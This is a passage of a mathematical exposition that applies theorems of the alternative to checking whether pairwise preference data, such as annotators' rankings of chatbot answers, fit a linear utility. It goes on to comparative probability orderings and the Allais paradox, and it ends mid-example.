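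In the running example, suppose all three preferences are weak. Then w·z1, w·z2 and w·z3 are non-negative and add up to zero, so each is zero. This gives w2 = 2w1 and w1 = 2w2, so the only solution is w = 0. If any of the three preferences is strict, the data are inconsistent. For instance, if she strictly prefers a to b, they are inconsistent because −z1 = z2 + z3 lies in the cone.

Suppose instead that she is indifferent between e and f. Then w1 + w2 = 0, so w = (k, −k) for some k, and z1 has value 3k while z2 has value −3k. She can strictly prefer a to b, with k = 1, but adding even a weak preference for c over d creates a conflict. The conflict remains if both preferences are reversed. The difference vectors are then −z1 and −z2, which sum to z3, so the certificate has weights 1, 1 and −1. This is why the weight on an indifference must be allowed to be positive or negative.

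For strict data with no zero difference vectors, consistency meant that C was pointed. This no longer holds once indifferences are included, because any indifference between options with different features puts a full line in C. Consistency then depends on whether any strict difference vector lies on a line in C, meaning that its negative is also in C. This condition also rules out a strict preference between options with identical features, because its difference vector is zero, which is its own negative and always belongs to C.

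If the feature values are rational, the certificate can be written in whole numbers, as with strict preferences. This follows from a version of Motzkin's theorem that Border takes from Stoer and Witzgall.

### Weak preferences that force ties

The three weak preferences above allowed only weights that made every comparison a tie. Stiemke's theorem identifies the data sets in which this happens. For any list of difference vectors, exactly one of these is true:

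- some w has w·z ≥ 0 on every record and w·z > 0 on at least one;
- some weights p1, …, pn, all positive, give p1z1 + … + pnzn = 0.

The second condition is stronger than the existence of a conflict certificate for strict data, which may put zero weight on some records. (The same theorem later decides whether a Bradley–Terry reward model has a finite best fit.)

Border's proof constructs the positive weights one record at a time. Suppose every w that makes one record strict reverses another. If we treat the first record as strict and the others as weak, the data are inconsistent, so they have a certificate with a positive weight on the first record. The same argument gives a certificate for each of the n records, and the sum of these certificates has positive weights on all of them. For the three weak preferences, these weights are equal.

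In other data sets, some records must be ties while others can be strict. Suppose the annotator weakly prefers e to b, e to f, and a to b. The first two difference vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are opposites, so every admissible w gives both a value of 0 and makes both records ties. The third is (2, −1), and the admissible weights (1, −1) give it a value of 3, so that record can be strict. Tucker's theorem, which von Stengel derives from Gordan's, shows that every list of weak preferences splits into two such groups. A single admissible w makes all the records in one group strict. The records in the other group are ties under every admissible w, and a certificate puts positive weight on exactly those records.

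### Positive feature weights

A separating vector w has a positive dot product with the difference vector of every strict preference, but its components can have any sign. Suppose the annotator strictly prefers b = (1, 2) to a = (3, 1), and a to d = (2, 2). The difference vectors are (−2, 1) and (1, −1). The weight vector (−2, −3) has a dot product of 1 with each, so the data are consistent with a linear utility.

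However, no separating vector for these data has positive components. The difference vectors add up to b − d = (−1, 0). She prefers b to a and a to d, so a utility that agrees with her must rank b above d. But d is more helpful than b and just as brief, so helpfulness must have a negative weight. Her preference for a over d also requires w1 > w2, so the weight on brevity must be negative too.

We can write the requirement of positive weights as additional records. Let ej be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The condition wj > 0 is the same as w·ej > 0, which expresses a strict preference for one more point of feature j when nothing else changes. Quah and Tang's assumption that more is better adds infinitely many comparisons to their data. For a linear utility, adding just the d vectors e1, …, ed has the same effect.

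Take strict data first. By Gordan's theorem, the enlarged data are inconsistent exactly when

p1z1 + … + pnzn + q1e1 + … + qded = 0

for some non-negative numbers that are not all zero. The terms with q add up to the vector (q1, …, qd), so the combination of the original difference vectors is (−q1, …, −qd), which has no positive component. The p's cannot all be zero, because then the q's would be zero as well. So a separating vector with all components positive exists exactly when no non-negative weights p1, …, pn, not all zero, make every component of p1z1 + … + pnzn zero or less.

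This is Ville's theorem. It is usually stated with non-negative rather than positive components of w, but the two requirements are equivalent for strict data because raising any zero components slightly preserves all the strict inequalities. Von Stengel proves Ville's theorem from Gordan's in essentially the same way, with one extra variable for each feature. He also recovers Gordan's theorem from Ville's by writing each unrestricted weight as the difference of two non-negative ones.

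For weak data, only the vectors e1, …, ed are strict, so Motzkin's theorem requires at least one of the q's to be positive. A w with all components positive therefore exists exactly when the preference cone meets the non-positive orthant (the set of vectors with no positive component) only at zero. Combinations of the records that equal zero do not rule out such a w. For example, weak records with difference vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) allow the weights (1, 1), which make both comparisons ties. If the same two records are strict, no such weights exist, by Ville's theorem.

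For weak preferences, it also matters whether weights can be zero. The weights (0, 1) satisfy a weak preference with difference vector (−1, 0), but no weights that are all positive do. Non-negative weights that are not all zero can satisfy every weak preference in a list exactly when no non-negative combination of the difference vectors is negative in every component.

Both versions can be interpreted as a game. One player chooses a feature at random with probabilities w, the other chooses a record with probabilities p, and the first player receives the difference in that feature on that record. Her guaranteed average payoff is the smallest w·z over the records, which is the margin of w when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the largest margin she can achieve equals the smallest value, over all choices of p, of the largest component of p1z1 + …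 + pnzn. Von Stengel shows that this theorem and Ville's can each be used to prove the other.

For the preferences b over a and a over d, the best weights are (0.4, 0.6), with a margin of −0.2. The other player's best probabilities are also 0.4 and 0.6, and averaging the records with these probabilities gives (−0.2, −0.2). Since both components are negative, no non-negative weights except zero would satisfy the two preferences, even if both were read as weak.

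Requiring positive weights makes sense only when people agree which direction of each feature is better. Recording length instead of brevity would flip the sign of that feature's weight. There is usually no reason to require a particular sign for the unlabeled coordinates inside a reward model.

### One theorem for all the cases

Mathematicians proved these results several times because they came to linear inequalities from unrelated problems and often did not know one another's work. *Different motivations and goals in the historical development of the theory* traces separate beginnings in Farkas's mechanics, Hermann Minkowski's geometry of numbers, and, in the United States, William Lovitt's 1916 paper on preferential voting. Stiemke's 1915 paper includes a proof of Gordan's theorem but, as von Stengel notes, does not cite Gordan, who had published in the same journal. Motzkin brought many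 of the versions together in his 1936 thesis, which Biggs describes as almost unknown until the 1950s.

*A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities* (Ball, 2023) combines them in a single theorem. It allows four kinds of condition: equalities, weak inequalities, groups of weak inequalities of which at least one must be strict, and strict inequalities. It can also require w to be non-negative. The combinations of these options, with right-hand sides either zero or arbitrary, give 60 special cases.

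The certificate gives each row a multiplier so that the multiplied rows add up to a contradiction. *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (2024), which contains computer-checked proofs of Farkas' lemma and related theorems, describes such a certificate as a way to derive 0 < 0. In Ball's theorem, a stricter condition on w is easier to contradict, so its multipliers have to meet a weaker requirement. Equalities allow multipliers of either sign. If the right-hand sides are zero, the contradiction requires either a positive multiplier on a strict row or positive multipliers on an entire "at least one strict" group.

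The table applies these rules to preference data, with Σpz standing for p1z1 + … + pnzn.

| Records | Required of w | Certificate that no such w exists | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weak | w·v < 0 for a given vector v | v = Σpz, with p ≥ 0 | Farkas |
| All strict | Agrees with every record | Σpz = 0, with p ≥ 0 and not all zero | Gordan |
| All weak | Agrees with every record, at least one strictly | Σpz = 0, with every p positive | Stiemke |
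| Strict, weak and indifferent | Agrees with every record | Σpz = 0, with p ≥ 0 except on indifferences, and p > 0 on some strict record | Motzkin |
| All strict | Agrees with every record; all components positive | Every component of Σpz is zero or less, with p ≥ 0 and not all zero | Ville |
| All weak | Agrees with every record; all components positive | No component of Σpz is positive and at least one is negative, with p ≥ 0 | Motzkin, with e1, …, ed as strict records |

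If one kind of row is missing, Ball drops its multipliers from the certificate. The version of Motzkin's theorem in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics assumes at least one strict row, but Ball shows that this is unnecessary. Without strict rows, no certificate can exist, which is correct because w = 0 satisfies every constraint.

Requiring w·z = 0 for every reported tie is a strong condition. With two features, two ties whose difference vectors are not parallel force w = 0, which rules out any strict preference. An annotator who calls two answers equally good may only mean that she noticed no difference. Ball's theorem also allows right-hand sides other than zero, so we could instead require w·z > 1 for a strict preference and −1 ≤ w·z ≤ 1 for a tie, making the unit of utility the smallest difference she notices.

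Under this reading, a certificate must still satisfy Σpz = 0, with weights of either sign on the ties and non-negative weights on the strict preferences, at least one of them positive. The total weight on the strict preferences must also be at least the total absolute weight on the ties.

Suppose the annotator prefers a to b and reports ties between c and d and between e and f. If the ties are exact, the data are inconsistent, because z1 + z2 + z3 = 0. With the threshold, the data are consistent, because the coefficients in this sum total 1 for the strict preference and 2 for the ties. For example, the feature weights (1, 0) give z1 a value of 2 and the other two a value of −1. If she prefers both a to b and c to d, and only e and f are tied, the totals are 2 and 1, and the data remain inconsistent.

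## Infinitely many preferences and the closure of the cone

Every recorded data set is finite, but people also state preferences as rules, and a rule can cover infinitely many comparisons. For example, annotators might follow a rule to choose the more helpful answer and use brevity only to break ties. The axioms of expected utility likewise concern a person's preferences over all lotteries. The definitions of C and S carry over to these cases, and each combination still uses only finitely many difference vectors.

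For finite data, a separating vector exists whenever S omits zero. The proof used the point of the convex hull nearest to zero, which exists because the hull of finitely many vectors is always closed, as is their cone. The hull of infinitely many vectors may not be closed, and then it may have no nearest point. With infinitely many comparisons, S can omit zero even though no linear utility fits.

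### A rule for breaking ties

Suppose the annotator always prefers the more helpful of two answers, and the briefer one if they are equally helpful. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because dictionaries order words this way. If the scores can be any real numbers, (s, t) is the difference vector of a strict preference exactly when s > 0, or s = 0 and t > 0. These vectors fill the open half-plane to the right of the vertical axis, together with the part of the axis above the origin. Adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another such vector, so they make up the whole strict preference cone S, which is convex and omits zero.

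No weight vector is positive on all of S. The weights (1, 0) give (0, 1) a value of 0, so they tie two equally helpful answers that differ in brevity. A small weight ε > 0 on brevity breaks that tie, but (1, ε) gives (ε, −2) a value of −ε, which reverses her preference for an answer that is slightly more helpful and two points less brief. Any separating vector w has a similar problem. It needs w2 > 0 because of (0, 1), but its value on (s, −1) is w1s − w2, which is negative once s is small enough.

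The failure depends on having infinitely many comparisons. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the weights (11, 1) reproduce the rule, because one point of helpfulness outweighs any possible difference in brevity. More generally, the weights (1, ε) fit any finite list of comparisons that follow the rule if ε > 0 is small enough, because the list has a smallest positive difference in helpfulness and a largest difference in brevity.

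### The closure condition

In finite dimensions, a separating vector exists exactly when the closure of S does not contain the negative of any vector in S.

For one direction, if w is positive on S, then it is non-negative on the closure of S and negative on −S, so those two sets are disjoint.

For the other direction, suppose that the closure of S does not meet −S. Choose as many linearly independent vectors w1, …, wk from the dual cone as possible, and let w be their sum. We claim that w is a separating vector.

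Let z be any element of S. By assumption, −z lies outside the closure of S, which is a closed convex cone. The nearest-point proof of Farkas' lemma works for any such cone, so it gives a vector v in the dual cone with v·(−z) < 0, which means v·z > 0. Since we chose as many independent vectors as possible, v is a combination of w1, …, wk, possibly with some negative coefficients. If every wi·z were zero, v·z would be zero too, so at least one wi·z is nonzero. Every wi·z is non-negative because wi is in the dual cone, and therefore w·z > 0.

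The vector w lies in the relative interior of the dual cone, meaning its interior within the subspace that the dual cone spans. Any other vector there also separates the data.

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the same theorem by induction on the number of features. He starts with a nonzero weight vector that is non-negative on S. If some comparisons are tied under these weights, he projects the cone onto a space with one fewer dimension, along a direction chosen so that the projection still satisfies the condition.

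In the lexicographic example, the closure of S is the half-plane s ≥ 0. It contains (0, −1), the negative of (0, 1), so the condition fails. The dual cone is the ray of weights (k, 0) with k ≥ 0, and every vector in its relative interior gives (0, 1) a value of zero, which is a tie.

For finite data, the condition reduces to the earlier one, that S does not contain zero. If S contains zero, then −S and the closure of S both contain zero, so they intersect. Conversely, suppose some v lies in both −S and the closure of S. Then −v lies in S, and v lies in C because C is closed for finite data. Adding a member of C to a member of S gives a member of S, so S contains v + (−v) = 0.

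The closure is also unnecessary for some infinite data sets. If the difference vectors form a closed and bounded set in finite dimensions, their convex hull is also closed and bounded, and the original nearest-point argument applies unchanged.

### Why the closure need not be pointed

Finite strict data require a pointed cone, but infinite data do not require the cone's closure to be pointed. Suppose the annotator prefers the more helpful of two answers and has no view about answers that are equally helpful. Then S is the open half-plane s > 0, and the weights (1, 0) separate the data. The closure of S includes the whole vertical axis, so it is not pointed. The closure condition still holds, as it should, because −S is the open half-plane s < 0, which does not meet the closure of S.

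In the same example, the dual cone has no interior, because the only separating vectors are positive multiples of (1, 0). The dual cone of consistent finite data always has an interior. With infinite data, it may also be impossible to rescale a separating vector so that w·z ≥ 1 for every difference z. For example, with one feature and the differences 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, every positive weight separates the data, but the margin is zero, so no weight gives every difference a value of at least 1.

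### What an Archimedean axiom adds

The closure condition is hard to interpret as a claim about a person's preferences. Aumann instead used an axiom about lotteries, which McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) restate in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Suppose a person prefers a mixture of lotteries x and y to a lottery z whenever the mixture gives x a positive probability, however small. The axiom then requires that she not prefer z to y. Economists call such axioms Archimedean. These axioms prevent one consideration from being infinitely more important than another.

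The tie-breaking rule violates this axiom if the annotator applies it to average scores. Let x be answer a = (3, 1), let y be an answer with scores (2, 1), and let z be answer d = (2, 2). A mixture that gives a with probability α and y otherwise has average scores (2 + α, 1), so she prefers it to d for every α > 0. But she also prefers d to y, because y is equally helpful and less brief.

In finite dimensions, the axiom is equivalent to the closure condition. This equivalence relies on the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. Together with transitivity, independence implies that the positive multiples of the recorded difference vectors form a convex cone.

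Let r = φ(x) − φ(z) and v = φ(y) − φ(z). The mixtures correspond to the points of the segment from v to r, excluding v. Under the axiom, if all these points lie in S, then −v does not. Such a v belongs to the closure of S, so the closure condition implies the axiom. The converse holds because every point v in the closure can be reached along such a segment from a point r in the relative interior of S. Fishburn uses this step to derive the closure condition from a slightly different Archimedean axiom.

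Fishburn's theorem covers lotteries over finitely many outcomes. If strict preferences are transitive and satisfy the independence and Archimedean axioms, some utility function gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility in every strict comparison. Fishburn credits the theory largely to Aumann, whose version also gives indifferent lotteries the same expected utility.

In 1964, Aumann published a correction to another part of his paper, Theorem B, which was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference order, or under either of two stronger Archimedean assumptions. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Aumann published another correction in 2019. The result for finitely many outcomes doesn't depend on these corrections, because Fishburn proves it in full. Fishburn returned to the subject in 1975 with *Separation theorems and expected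 utilities*, which Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok cite in their 2004 paper on sets of utilities.

No finite data set can refute the Archimedean axiom. If the data have a conflict certificate, they conflict with transitivity and independence. If they have no certificate, some linear utility fits them, and preferences that follow a linear utility satisfy the axiom. For example, some set of weights would fit any finite number of answers from the annotator who breaks ties by brevity, even though no single set of weights describes her rule.

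Without the axiom, a list of weight vectors, applied in order, can still represent the preferences. If S does not contain zero, some nonzero w is non-negative on all of S. The vectors in S on which w is zero lie in a subspace with one dimension fewer, where we can repeat the step. After at most d steps, every vector in S has a positive value under the first weight vector that gives it a nonzero value. For the tie-breaking rule, the list is (1, 0) followed by (0, 1).

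For infinite data, the absence of a conflict certificate guarantees only a lexicographic utility, which uses an ordered list of weight vectors. The Archimedean axiom allows a single weight vector to replace the list. In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) proves a representation theorem for preferences that are continuous only within some convex set of options, and uses Aumann's theorem for incomplete preferences.

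### Representation by a set of utilities

A single linear utility compares every pair of options, so it fills in comparisons that an incomplete preference relation leaves open. A multi-utility representation can keep them open by using a set of utilities. The person weakly prefers x to y exactly when x has at least as high a value as y under every utility in the set. If x has a higher value under one utility and y has a higher value under another, she does not rank the two options.

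The dual cone is the largest set of linear utilities that could serve this purpose. By the bipolar theorem, in the form given by Aryal, all these utilities assign a nonnegative value to a change exactly when the change lies in the closure of the preference cone. For finitely many comparisons this is Farkas' lemma, and the same nearest-point proof covers infinitely many.

A linear multi-utility representation therefore exists exactly when the cone C of weak preferences is closed, and C is always closed when the data are finite. For the two comparisons z1 = (2, −1) and z2 = (−1, 2), the weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) are enough to represent the preferences, because C consists of exactly the vectors for which both weighted sums are non-negative.

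Each of these two utilities assigns equal value to the two options in one of the recorded comparisons. If the comparisons are strict, we may want every utility in the set to rank them strictly. McCarthy and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever a multi-utility representation exists and at least one utility respects all the strict preferences. Adding any positive multiple of that utility, however small, to each of the others makes them strict. In the example, we could use (1, 2) + t(1, 1) and (2, 1) + t(1, 1) for all t > 0. No finite set of strict utilities would work, because finitely many utilities that are all positive on z1 are also positive on vectors just outside C.

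If the cone is not closed, the set of utilities loses some of the person's preferences. Under the tie-breaking rule, the admissible weights are (k, 0) with k ≥ 0. They all weakly approve (0, −1), a loss of brevity with no gain in helpfulness, because they treat it as a tie. The annotator strictly rejects this change. (Aryal's discussion of lexicographic preferences also admits positive weights on the second feature, but the calculation with (1, ε) rules them out.)

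The corresponding axiom is stronger than the one Aumann used. Both apply when the person ranks every mixture of x and y with some chance of x above z. The stronger axiom concludes that she weakly prefers y to z, while Aumann's concludes only that she doesn't prefer z to y, so she may leave the two unranked. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Aumann considered the stronger axiom too demanding for his purposes. They call it mixture continuity and show that in finite dimensions it holds exactly when the cone of weak preferences is closed.

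The annotator who has no view about equally helpful answers satisfies Aumann's axiom. She violates mixture continuity, because it would require her to be indifferent between those answers. A single utility can agree with all her strict preferences, but no set of linear utilities can reproduce her lack of a view, because the only nonzero weights that fit are (1, 0) and its positive multiples, which all give equally helpful answers the same utility.

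### Infinitely many features

The results so far assume finitely many features, as in a reward model. Some of them fail for lotteries over infinitely many outcomes, which have one feature for each outcome.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok studied lotteries over a compact metric space of prizes, such as all sums of money from 0 to 100 dollars. As McCarthy and colleagues report the theorem, a weak preference relation that satisfies independence can be represented by a set of continuous utilities if it is closed. The relation is closed if, whenever two sequences of lotteries converge and each lottery in the first is weakly preferred to its counterpart in the second, the limit of the first is weakly preferred to the limit of the second. Dubra and his co-authors asked whether a weaker kind of continuity would be enough.

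McCarthy and colleagues show that mixture continuity is not enough when there are infinitely many prizes. It concerns only points at the end of a segment inside the cone, and in a space of uncountable dimension the closure can contain other points. Their counterexample, adapted from a construction by Klee, uses uncountably many basis vectors, one of which is labelled b. Each finite set of n other basis vectors gives a new vector, equal to b plus 1/n² times their sum, and these new vectors generate the cone.

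The vector b is not in this cone, and no segment inside the cone ends at b. For any linear utility, there is a number M that bounds its absolute value on uncountably many of the basis vectors. For a set of n of these vectors, the added term has a value of at most M/n, which tends to zero as n grows. Every linear utility that is non-negative on the cone is therefore also non-negative on b, even though b is not a weak preference. This cannot happen with only countably many dimensions, and mixture continuity is then enough for a multi-utility representation.

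Finding one utility that respects every strict preference is a separate problem. *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces* (Kannai, 1963) gives a preference order on a space of countably infinite dimension that has no utility, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist in various linear spaces. By the bipolar theorem, the closure condition means that for each strict preference, some admissible utility respects it strictly. The remaining difficulty is combining these utilities into one that strictly respects all the strict preferences.

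In finite dimensions, the proof added up finitely many weight vectors. In countably infinite dimension, the results of McCarthy and colleagues imply that countably many utilities are enough, and we can add them with coefficients that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. The closure condition therefore still guarantees a linear utility, so Kannai's order must include a strict preference for which no admissible utility gives the preferred option a higher value.

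In uncountable dimension, the closure condition is no longer sufficient. McCarthy and colleagues construct a relation with a multi-utility representation in which an uncountable sequence of options runs from better to worse, each with an immediate successor. A utility that respected these preferences would leave a gap between the value of each option and that of the next. These gaps would not overlap, and each would contain a rational number, so there would have to be uncountably many rational numbers. There are only countably many, so no real-valued utility, linear or not, respects all the strict preferences.

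## The same condition in probability judgements and expected utility

In the theory of lotteries, the features are probabilities and the unknown weights are utilities. When someone judges which of two events is more probable, the unknown weights are probabilities. Like comparisons of films or chatbot answers, these judgements are attractive as data because they appear to be more reliable and more stable over time than numerical estimates (Ibeling, Icard and colleagues, *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, 2023).

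### Events described by their outcomes

Suppose exactly one of n outcomes will occur. An event is a set of outcomes, and we can describe it by n features, where feature j is 1 if the event contains outcome j and 0 otherwise. If wj is the probability of outcome j, then w·φ(X) is the probability of X. A judgement that X is more probable than Y therefore gives one strict linear inequality, with a difference vector whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. Probabilities must also be non-negative, which adds the weak records e1, …, en. The requirement that they sum to one only fixes the scale of w.

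In 1931, Bruno de Finetti asked which orderings of events agree with a probability distribution. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) lists his axioms. The ordering must be complete and transitive, no event may rank below the empty event, and the certain event must rank above it. Adding the same outcomes to two events that contain none of them must not change how the two compare.

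This last axiom makes the comparison of two events depend only on their difference vector, because the outcomes they share cancel in the subtraction. Together with transitivity, it also lets us add two difference vectors, provided the sum is again the difference between two events. Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, follow Fishburn in calling the resulting set of vectors a discrete cone. Unlike an ordinary cone, a discrete cone excludes sums that contain a 2 or a −2.

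De Finetti conjectured that when there are finitely many outcomes, any ordering of events that satisfies his axioms agrees with some probability. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg refuted this in *Intuitive Probability on Finite Sets* (1959) with an ordering in which the conflict depends on sums of this excluded kind.

### Four judgements about five outcomes

Their ordering includes these four judgements about the outcomes 1 to 5.

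| More probable | Less probable | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} | z1 = (−1, 0, −1, 1, 0) |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} | z2 = (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0) |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} | z3 = (1, 0, −1, −1, 1) |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} | z4 = (1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |

In each of the first two columns, outcomes 1, 3 and 4 appear twice and outcomes 2 and 5 appear once. The difference vectors therefore sum to zero, so giving each judgement a weight of 1 produces a conflict certificate, and no probability distribution agrees with all four judgements.

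Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, interprets such a conflict in terms of bets. For each row, a person chooses between a bet that pays a dollar if the first event occurs and a bet that pays a dollar if the second occurs. The person always takes the first bet and expects those four bets to do better than the four rejected ones. But both sets of bets pay two dollars if outcome 1, 3 or 4 occurs and one dollar otherwise. Snow considers this milder than a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, because the person loses nothing. The person's mistake is to value one set of bets above another that always pays the same.

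De Finetti's axioms do not rule out the conflict because the sum of any two of the four vectors contains a 2 or a −2. For instance, z1 + z2 = (−2, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the first two judgements imply that outcome 2 is more than twice as probable as outcome 1. The other two give z3 + z4 = (2, −1, 0, 0, 0), so they imply that outcome 2 is less than twice as probable as outcome 1. These conclusions contradict each other, but an ordering of the events cannot express either of them.

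To complete the counterexample, we must extend the four judgements to an ordering of all 32 events that satisfies the axioms. Conder and Slinko give a general method, which simplifies one of Fishburn's. Here we can assign 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 points to the five outcomes, in that order, and rank events by their total points. The two events in each row of the table then tie, with totals of 6, 7, 11 and 12. The only other ties come from adding the same outcomes to both events in a row. We break every tie in the direction of the corresponding judgement.

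This ordering is complete, ranks every non-empty event above the empty one, and depends only on difference vectors. It is also transitive. Suppose that X ranks above Y, and Y above Z. If X and Y differ in points, or Y and Z do, then X has more points than Z. If all three had the same number of points, φ(X) − φ(Z) would be the sum of two vectors from the table, possibly the same one twice, and would have an entry of 2 or −2. A difference between events cannot have such an entry, so no three different events have the same number of points.

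Dividing the points by 24 gives a probability distribution that reverses none of the judgements, although it turns some into ties. Conder and Slinko call an ordering almost representable when such a distribution exists. By Stiemke's theorem, any distribution that reverses none of the four judgements in the table makes all four ties.

A fair coin would reveal the conflict. Suppose the person considers the coin fair whichever outcome occurs, and compares "outcome 2 and heads" with outcome 1. By de Finetti's axioms, her first two judgements imply that "outcome 2 and heads" is more probable, and the other two imply the opposite. Snow reports that de Finetti knew auxiliary events of this kind could rescue his conjecture. De Finetti didn't pursue the idea, perhaps because he wanted a foundation based only on a person's beliefs about the original events.

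With four or fewer outcomes, every strict ordering that satisfies the axioms has an agreeing probability. Conder and Slinko enumerated the orderings for five and six outcomes by computer, with the outcomes labelled from most to least probable. With five outcomes there are 546 orderings. Of these, 30 have no agreeing probability, but all 30 are almost representable. With six outcomes there are 169,444 orderings. Of these, 45,257 (about 27%) have no agreeing probability, and 5,202 of those are not almost representable either.

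### Scott's cancellation conditions

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the conditions missing from de Finetti's list. Dana Scott restated them in linear algebra in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964). Suppose a person judges X1 at least as probable as Y1, X2 at least as probable as Y2, and so on up to Xm and Ym, with repeated pairs allowed. If each outcome belongs to as many of the X's as of the Y's, Scott's condition requires her to judge the two events in every pair equally probable.

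A violation is a conflict certificate for mixed strict and weak records, in which the weight on each comparison is the number of times it appears in the list and at least one comparison is strict. As *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) explains, Scott proved that his conditions are sufficient by separating sets of difference vectors with a hyperplane through the origin. For an incomplete list of judgements, Motzkin's theorem gives the corresponding test once we add the records e1, …, en as weak preferences and a strict preference for the certain event over the empty one.

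Weights in a certificate can be any non-negative numbers, but the number of repetitions must be whole. This makes no difference for events, because their features are rational and inconsistent data with rational features always have a whole-number certificate, as noted earlier. With irrational features, a whole-number certificate may not exist. For example, with one feature and the differences 1 and −√2, the weights must be in the ratio √2 to 1, and no two whole numbers have that ratio.

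A shortest certificate also contains at most n + 1 different comparisons, where n is the number of outcomes. If it contains m, their difference vectors satisfy only one linear relation, up to scale, because a second would let us eliminate a comparison, as in the proof that the preference cone is closed. The vectors therefore span m − 1 dimensions, and since they lie in an n-dimensional space, m − 1 is at most n.

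Scott's method also applies to options that combine levels of several attributes, with a separate unknown score for each level. The features then indicate which levels an option has. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, gives an example from Fishburn with two attributes at three levels each. In terms of chatbot answers, it might involve these three preferences:

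- a medium-length formal answer over a short neutral one;
- a short casual answer over a long formal one;
- a long neutral answer over a medium-length casual one.

Each length and each tone appears once among the chosen answers and once among the rejected ones, so no additive scores fit these three preferences. Fishburn's complete ordering of the nine options contains all three, but no two of its comparisons conflict on their own. In general, a shortest certificate that no additive scores fit uses at most L − n + 1 comparisons, where L is the total number of levels across all attributes and n is the number of attributes.

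### How long the conditions have to be

Scott's conditions form an infinite list, but for n outcomes we need only those with at most n + 1 different comparisons. In 1996, Fishburn asked whether fewer comparisons are enough. He defined f(n) as the smallest k such that a strict ordering for n outcomes always has an agreeing probability if it satisfies de Finetti's axioms and has no conflict among k or fewer different comparisons. The axioms already rule out conflicts among two or three comparisons, so the first condition that adds anything to them involves four, as in the five-outcome example.

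Fishburn proved that f(5) = 4 and that f(n) is at least n − 1 for all larger n. He conjectured that f(n) always equals n − 1. Conder and Slinko confirmed this for six outcomes but found a counterexample with seven. They assigned the outcomes 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11 points, which produces seven basic ties, and broke the ties so that the seven difference vectors sum to zero. In the resulting ordering, no set of fewer than seven comparisons conflicts, so f(7) is at least 7.

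Slinko reports that Conder later showed that f(n) is at least n for every n from 7 to 13, and that Marshall showed the same for many primes from 131 upwards. Conder and Slinko conjecture that f(n) = n for all n ≥ 7. Slinko suggests reading f(n) as a measure of how rational a person must be to evaluate any portfolio of bets on n outcomes correctly.

A conflict can be longer when repeated comparisons are counted. Conder and Slinko constructed another ordering of events on seven outcomes, with a certificate that uses six comparisons once each and a seventh twice. No certificate for this ordering has fewer than eight comparisons, counting repetitions.

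Therefore, no fixed finite list of conditions can work for every number of outcomes. In *Measurement*, a lecture published in 1972, Suppes contrasts this with simple orderings, where checking pairs and triples of objects is enough for a finite set of any size. In *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, Scott and Suppes (1958) had already proved a similar negative result for comparisons of differences, such as whether two tones are closer in pitch than two others.

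For probability judgements, the negative result follows from the bounds on f(n). Suppose each axiom in a finite list holds whenever an agreeing probability exists and concerns at most k arbitrary events. Any k events divide the outcomes into at most 2ᵏ groups, and an axiom about them can only involve comparisons between unions of these groups. If we treat each group as a single outcome, any conflict among these comparisons can be found in at most 2ᵏ + 1 of them.

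By Fishburn's lower bound, when n is at least 2ᵏ + 3, there is an ordering that has no agreeing probability and whose shortest conflict uses at least 2ᵏ + 2 comparisons. This ordering does have an agreeing probability when restricted to the unions of any 2ᵏ or fewer groups. It therefore satisfies all the proposed axioms, so they don't guarantee an agreeing probability for the whole ordering.

This argument covers only axioms about events that the person already compares. An axiom that asserts the existence of further events, such as tosses of a fair coin, can avoid the limit. So can a language that expresses addition. Ibeling and colleagues prove that a logical language for comparing the probabilities of events has no finite set of axioms, but they give a finite set for a language that can also compare sums of probabilities. Allowing sums does not move the problem of deciding whether a statement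 can be true into a harder complexity class.

### Choices between lotteries with known probabilities

For lotteries with known probabilities, only the utilities of the prizes are unknown. The independence axiom plays the same role here as de Finetti's axiom about shared outcomes. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, only shortens their difference vector, because the third lottery's contribution cancels.

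A conflict certificate for such choices describes two compound lotteries. To construct them, we scale the weights p1, …, pn to sum to one and draw the i-th recorded choice with probability pi. The first compound lottery then gives the person the lottery she chose in that record, and the second gives her the one she rejected. By independence and transitivity, she should strictly prefer the first. But by the certificate equation, each prize has the same overall probability in both, so the two compound lotteries are identical.

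By Gordan's theorem, strict choices fit some expected utility exactly when no such pair of compound lotteries exists. We can run this test even if she never faced a choice between mixtures. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) similarly points out that the usual independence axiom assumes every mixture of the options is available, so a finite set of options needs a cancellation axiom instead.

Maurice Allais proposed the best-known conflict of this kind in 1953. It consists of two choices, with prizes in dollars:

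- A pays 1 million for certain. B pays 5 million with probability 10%, 1 million with probability 89%, and nothing with probability 1%.
- C pays 1 million with probability 11% and otherwise nothing. D pays 5 million with probability 10% and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A over B, because it is certain, and D over C, because the chances of winning are almost equal and the prize is larger. Listing the probabilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million in that order, the difference vectors are

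A − B = (0, 1, 0) − (0.01, 0.89, 0.10) = (−0.01, 0.11, −0.10),

D − C = (0.90, 0, 0.10) − (0.89, 0.11, 0) = (0.01, −0.11, 0.10).

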